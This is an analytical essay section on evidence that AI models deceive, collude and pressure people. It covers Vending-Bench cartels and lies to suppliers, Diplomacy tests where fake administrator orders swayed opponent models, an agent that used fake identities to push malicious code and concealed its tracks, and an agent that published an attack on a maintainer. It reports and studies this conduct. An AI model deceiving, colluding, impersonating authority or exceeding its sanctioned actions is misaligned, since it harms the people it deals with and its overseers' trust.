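Simulated businesses allow more time for deception to develop. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with \$500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, haggles by email, sets prices and answers customers, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the model that only the final bank balance counts. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs gives the models instructions but no practice, although the models' developers may have used similar exercises in RL.

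Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has the latest results, which show little connection between dishonesty and income. The balances below come from the version in which each model runs its business alone, and the conduct described comes from both versions.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | \$15,515 | Never lied |
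| GPT-6 Sol | \$14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | \$11,182 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | \$10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | \$9,235 | Lied to suppliers, rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying \$1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it was paying \$1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give. The new supplier, which was simulated and trying to get a good price for itself, matched the invented quote. The model told a plausible lie and profited from it, but the tactic took only one email, and the supplier didn't check the claim.

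Inc. Russia describes an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel where nobody would sell drinks, which cost \$1.50 wholesale, for less than \$2.15. Its rivals agreed, and it promptly cut its own price to \$2.14. Water sales at Claude Opus 5's machine fell to zero overnight. When Opus also charged \$2.14 the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded that Opus be penalized.

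Suppose the three machines split sales equally when their prices match, and otherwise the cheapest machine makes every sale. An honest member of the cartel earns 65 cents on a third of the drinks, while a cheat earns 64 cents on all of them. One day of cheating therefore earns about two extra days of honest profit. That is worthwhile if the rivals only match the new price, but a week-long price war would have cost the cheat more than it gained. In a longer deception, according to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and concealed this for a week while both of Kimi's competitors undercut its prices.

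Such tactics can work without being the best way to make money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces and paid customers only \$8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two truces, paid \$655 in refunds, and still won. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a Claude model that behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. That model also had to compress its record of earlier events more often, so honesty may not be why it earned less.

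Within a few months, Claude models went from forming cartels to mostly avoiding them, then back to forming them, and then to refusing. All of them presumably knew how a cartel works, so their disposition seems to have changed. A plain instruction can also shift disposition. In the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, telling the models not to coerce reduced their worst conduct, according to TechRepublic.

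Inc. Russia notes that the models knew they were in a simulation, so they may have treated ruthlessness as part of the game. TechFeed points out that in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among the company's recent models. How often a model deceives evidently depends a good deal on the test.

### Talking one's way out of trouble in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, up to seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time, so anyone can break a promise before the others can react. Meta's program Cicero reached human level at the game in 2022. It combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with a planning algorithm, and Meta trained it specifically for Diplomacy on records of human play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy,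 not better communication. Its wins are therefore weaker evidence of skilled manipulation than they might seem.

Duffy and colleagues had general-purpose models play the game without any training for it. In one experiment, all the other players regarded Turkey as an enemy, and the model playing Turkey had one round of negotiation to improve relations. The researchers told it which method to use. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did best, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost no success with any method. All three models had the same instructions, so the difference between them seems to reflect skill.

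The opponents in this experiment were copies of Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and had a weakness that human players don't share. A message posing as an administrator's order worked about as often as the best ordinary method and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. A model that practised against such opponents could learn to write fake orders instead of to persuade. The researchers also counted any attitude better than "enemy" as a success, so the experiment doesn't show whether the opponents stopped attacking.

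In full games, OpenAI's o3 built a large army and stayed on good terms with its neighbours, but it scored about the same as Kimi K2. With negotiation switched off, o3 did clearly better than Kimi K2. The researchers suspect that staying on good terms with its allies had made o3 reluctant to take their territory. If so, o3 could win trust but didn't exploit it, like the car sellers who knew what the buyer wanted but gained nothing from it.

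### Two maintainers who said no

Real people resisted AI agents in two incidents in 2026. Both targets maintained open-source software, so they decided which contributions from the public to accept.

*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cyber-security exercise in which agents had open internet access and some of the developers' safety filters were off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused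 the code.

Nobody had told this agent to deceive anyone. It chose a social strategy to complete a technical task, carried it out over several steps and responded to a setback, which is more live execution than the blackmail tests required. It failed against a person who was free to refuse, although AISI thinks that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions occurred in a single run, which leaves nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, with at least one unsanctioned action. But only some of those actions targeted people, and the agents sometimes wrongly believed that the task had no legitimate solution. The institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

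In the other incident, in February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the contribution. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

The attack didn't get the code accepted. A threat works by giving the target a way to avoid harm, but this agent did the harm first, so it had little left to bargain with. According to Matt's blog post *Misaligned PRs*, the agent later apologised. An attack can still hurt its target when it fails. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him, which it admitted an AI tool had made up.

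It is also unclear how much of this conduct came from the agent. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to an account by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The operator had switched between models from several companies and left the agent running for six days after the attack. The incident is therefore weak evidence about any particular model's disposition.

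### Hardly any direct evidence about bribery

None of these tests gave a model an official to bribe, so they don't measure how often models offer bribes or how often those bribes work. The nearest case comes from the Arena, where Claude Opus 5 offered its rivals bulk discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* describes this as "threats and bribes". But a discount helps the rival's own business, whereas a bribe pays an official to betray an employer, so each side must trust the other to keep quiet.

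A controlled test would need a simulated official who might accept, refuse or report a bribe for a contract, and a lawful way to win the same contract. Researchers could then record how often a model offers a bribe, whether it first checks if the official seems willing, and whether it stops when he shows unease.

### What words alone can't supply

Manipulating an institution means getting it to serve your own purposes by influencing its people and procedures, usually over a long period. The supplier's agent might first have to win over an official, then get his colleague's signature, and later satisfy an auditor. Conversational skill helps at every stage, but the agent also needs things that conversation can't provide.

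Success can depend on an agent's standing as well as its skill. An official agrees to meet a supplier because he knows it or someone who vouches for it. The fake identities in the AISI incident had no such history, and an experienced maintainer has good reason to distrust strangers who suddenly support a questionable contribution. Resources matter too, since an agent can't promise jobs in the official's district unless its company will create them. RL on an agent's messages won't give it money or standing, and without them it may fail however skilfully it talks.

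The official must also believe that the agent will keep its promises. People often keep their word because they expect to deal with each other again, but a Vending-Bench simulation has a known end after one year, so a model faces no consequences for breaking a promise on the last day. People in real institutions remember broken promises for much longer, and an agent whose company may replace it next month has trouble making promises that anyone would rely on.

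An improper arrangement becomes harder to keep secret as more people know about it and more time passes. If four people know and each has a 3% chance per month of revealing it, the secret survives six months with probability $0.97^{24}$, or 48%. A lawful campaign avoids this problem, which is one reason a model that learns from results might come to prefer lawful campaigns.

Finally, the agent has to stay consistent for months. Language models used to be clearly weak at this. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that every model tested had runs in which it forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or fell into loops from which it rarely recovered. The best models now run the simulated business profitably for a year, so consistency is probably less of an obstacle than it was. But running a business with many separate suppliers is easier than maintaining a relationship with one official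 who remembers everything the agent has told him.

### Two results a year

RL would also get very little feedback from real campaigns. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained their haggling buyer on about 30,700 negotiations, 512 at a time, over 60 updates. At ten minutes per negotiation, those updates would take ten hours, but they would take 30 years if each episode were a campaign that the developer could judge only after six months.

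Running more campaigns at once produces more rewards but doesn't add rounds of learning. With 15,350 campaigns under way at any time, the developer would collect 30,700 rewards a year, but in only two batches. If a strategy was rewarded in January, that reward couldn't affect the model's behaviour until the next batch of campaigns, which wouldn't produce rewards until July.

A real supplier would have far fewer campaigns. Suppose it has 12 bids under way at any time and gets 24 results a year. Suppose also that asking officials early about blame raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. By the formula given earlier for telling an effect from chance, the supplier would need about 150 campaigns with the question and 150 without to detect the difference, which is more than twelve years of results. Credit assignment adds to the difficulty because each result covers thousands of messages.

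Developers also replace models quickly. Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5 less than two months after the release of Opus 5. A model that started a six-month campaign would probably be out of date before the first reward arrived. Its successor could train on the records but would be learning from another model's conversations.

Developers have two ways to speed this up, both imperfect. The first is to reward intermediate results, such as a meeting or a favourable draft of the tender rules. These come sooner but can mislead, because an official may agree to another meeting to collect evidence. The second is to simulate the whole campaign. Andon Labs puts the cost of a simulated year at \$104 with GPT-6 Sol and \$810 with GPT-6 Astra, so 30,700 such years would cost between \$3.2 million and \$25 million. A large developer could afford that. Making a simulated ministry react to six months of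 pressure as a real one would is harder, and checking that it does still requires slow, real campaigns.

### Can short practice prepare a model for a long campaign?

Training on short episodes might prepare a model to run a long campaign, because a campaign consists largely of ordinary conversations and emails. Reading a hesitation, timing a concession and keeping accurate notes are useful in both a ten-minute negotiation and a six-month one. A model could practise these skills thousands of times in short episodes and learn from text how ministries work, so RL would never need to reward a complete campaign. The AISI incident makes this more plausible, since an agent working on a hacking exercise devised a social strategy that extended well beyond one message. But in the earlier experiments on combining skills, some models that had mastered the parts still couldn't put them together.

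RL on single negotiations can also teach the wrong lesson, because it rewards bluffs whose consequences come after the episode ends. The cologne buyer could safely bluff about its limit because it never met that seller again. An official would have six months to find out that the agent's "final offer" was false, and would believe the agent less the next time.

Researchers could test which effect is stronger by training a model only on short negotiations, then having it run a business in a year-long simulation where suppliers remember past dealings and tell each other about them. For comparison, the same model without that training would run the same business. If the trained model earned more throughout the year, its skills would have carried over. If it got better prices in January but few suppliers would deal with it by June, the training would have improved its haggling but harmed its ability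 to maintain long-term business relationships.
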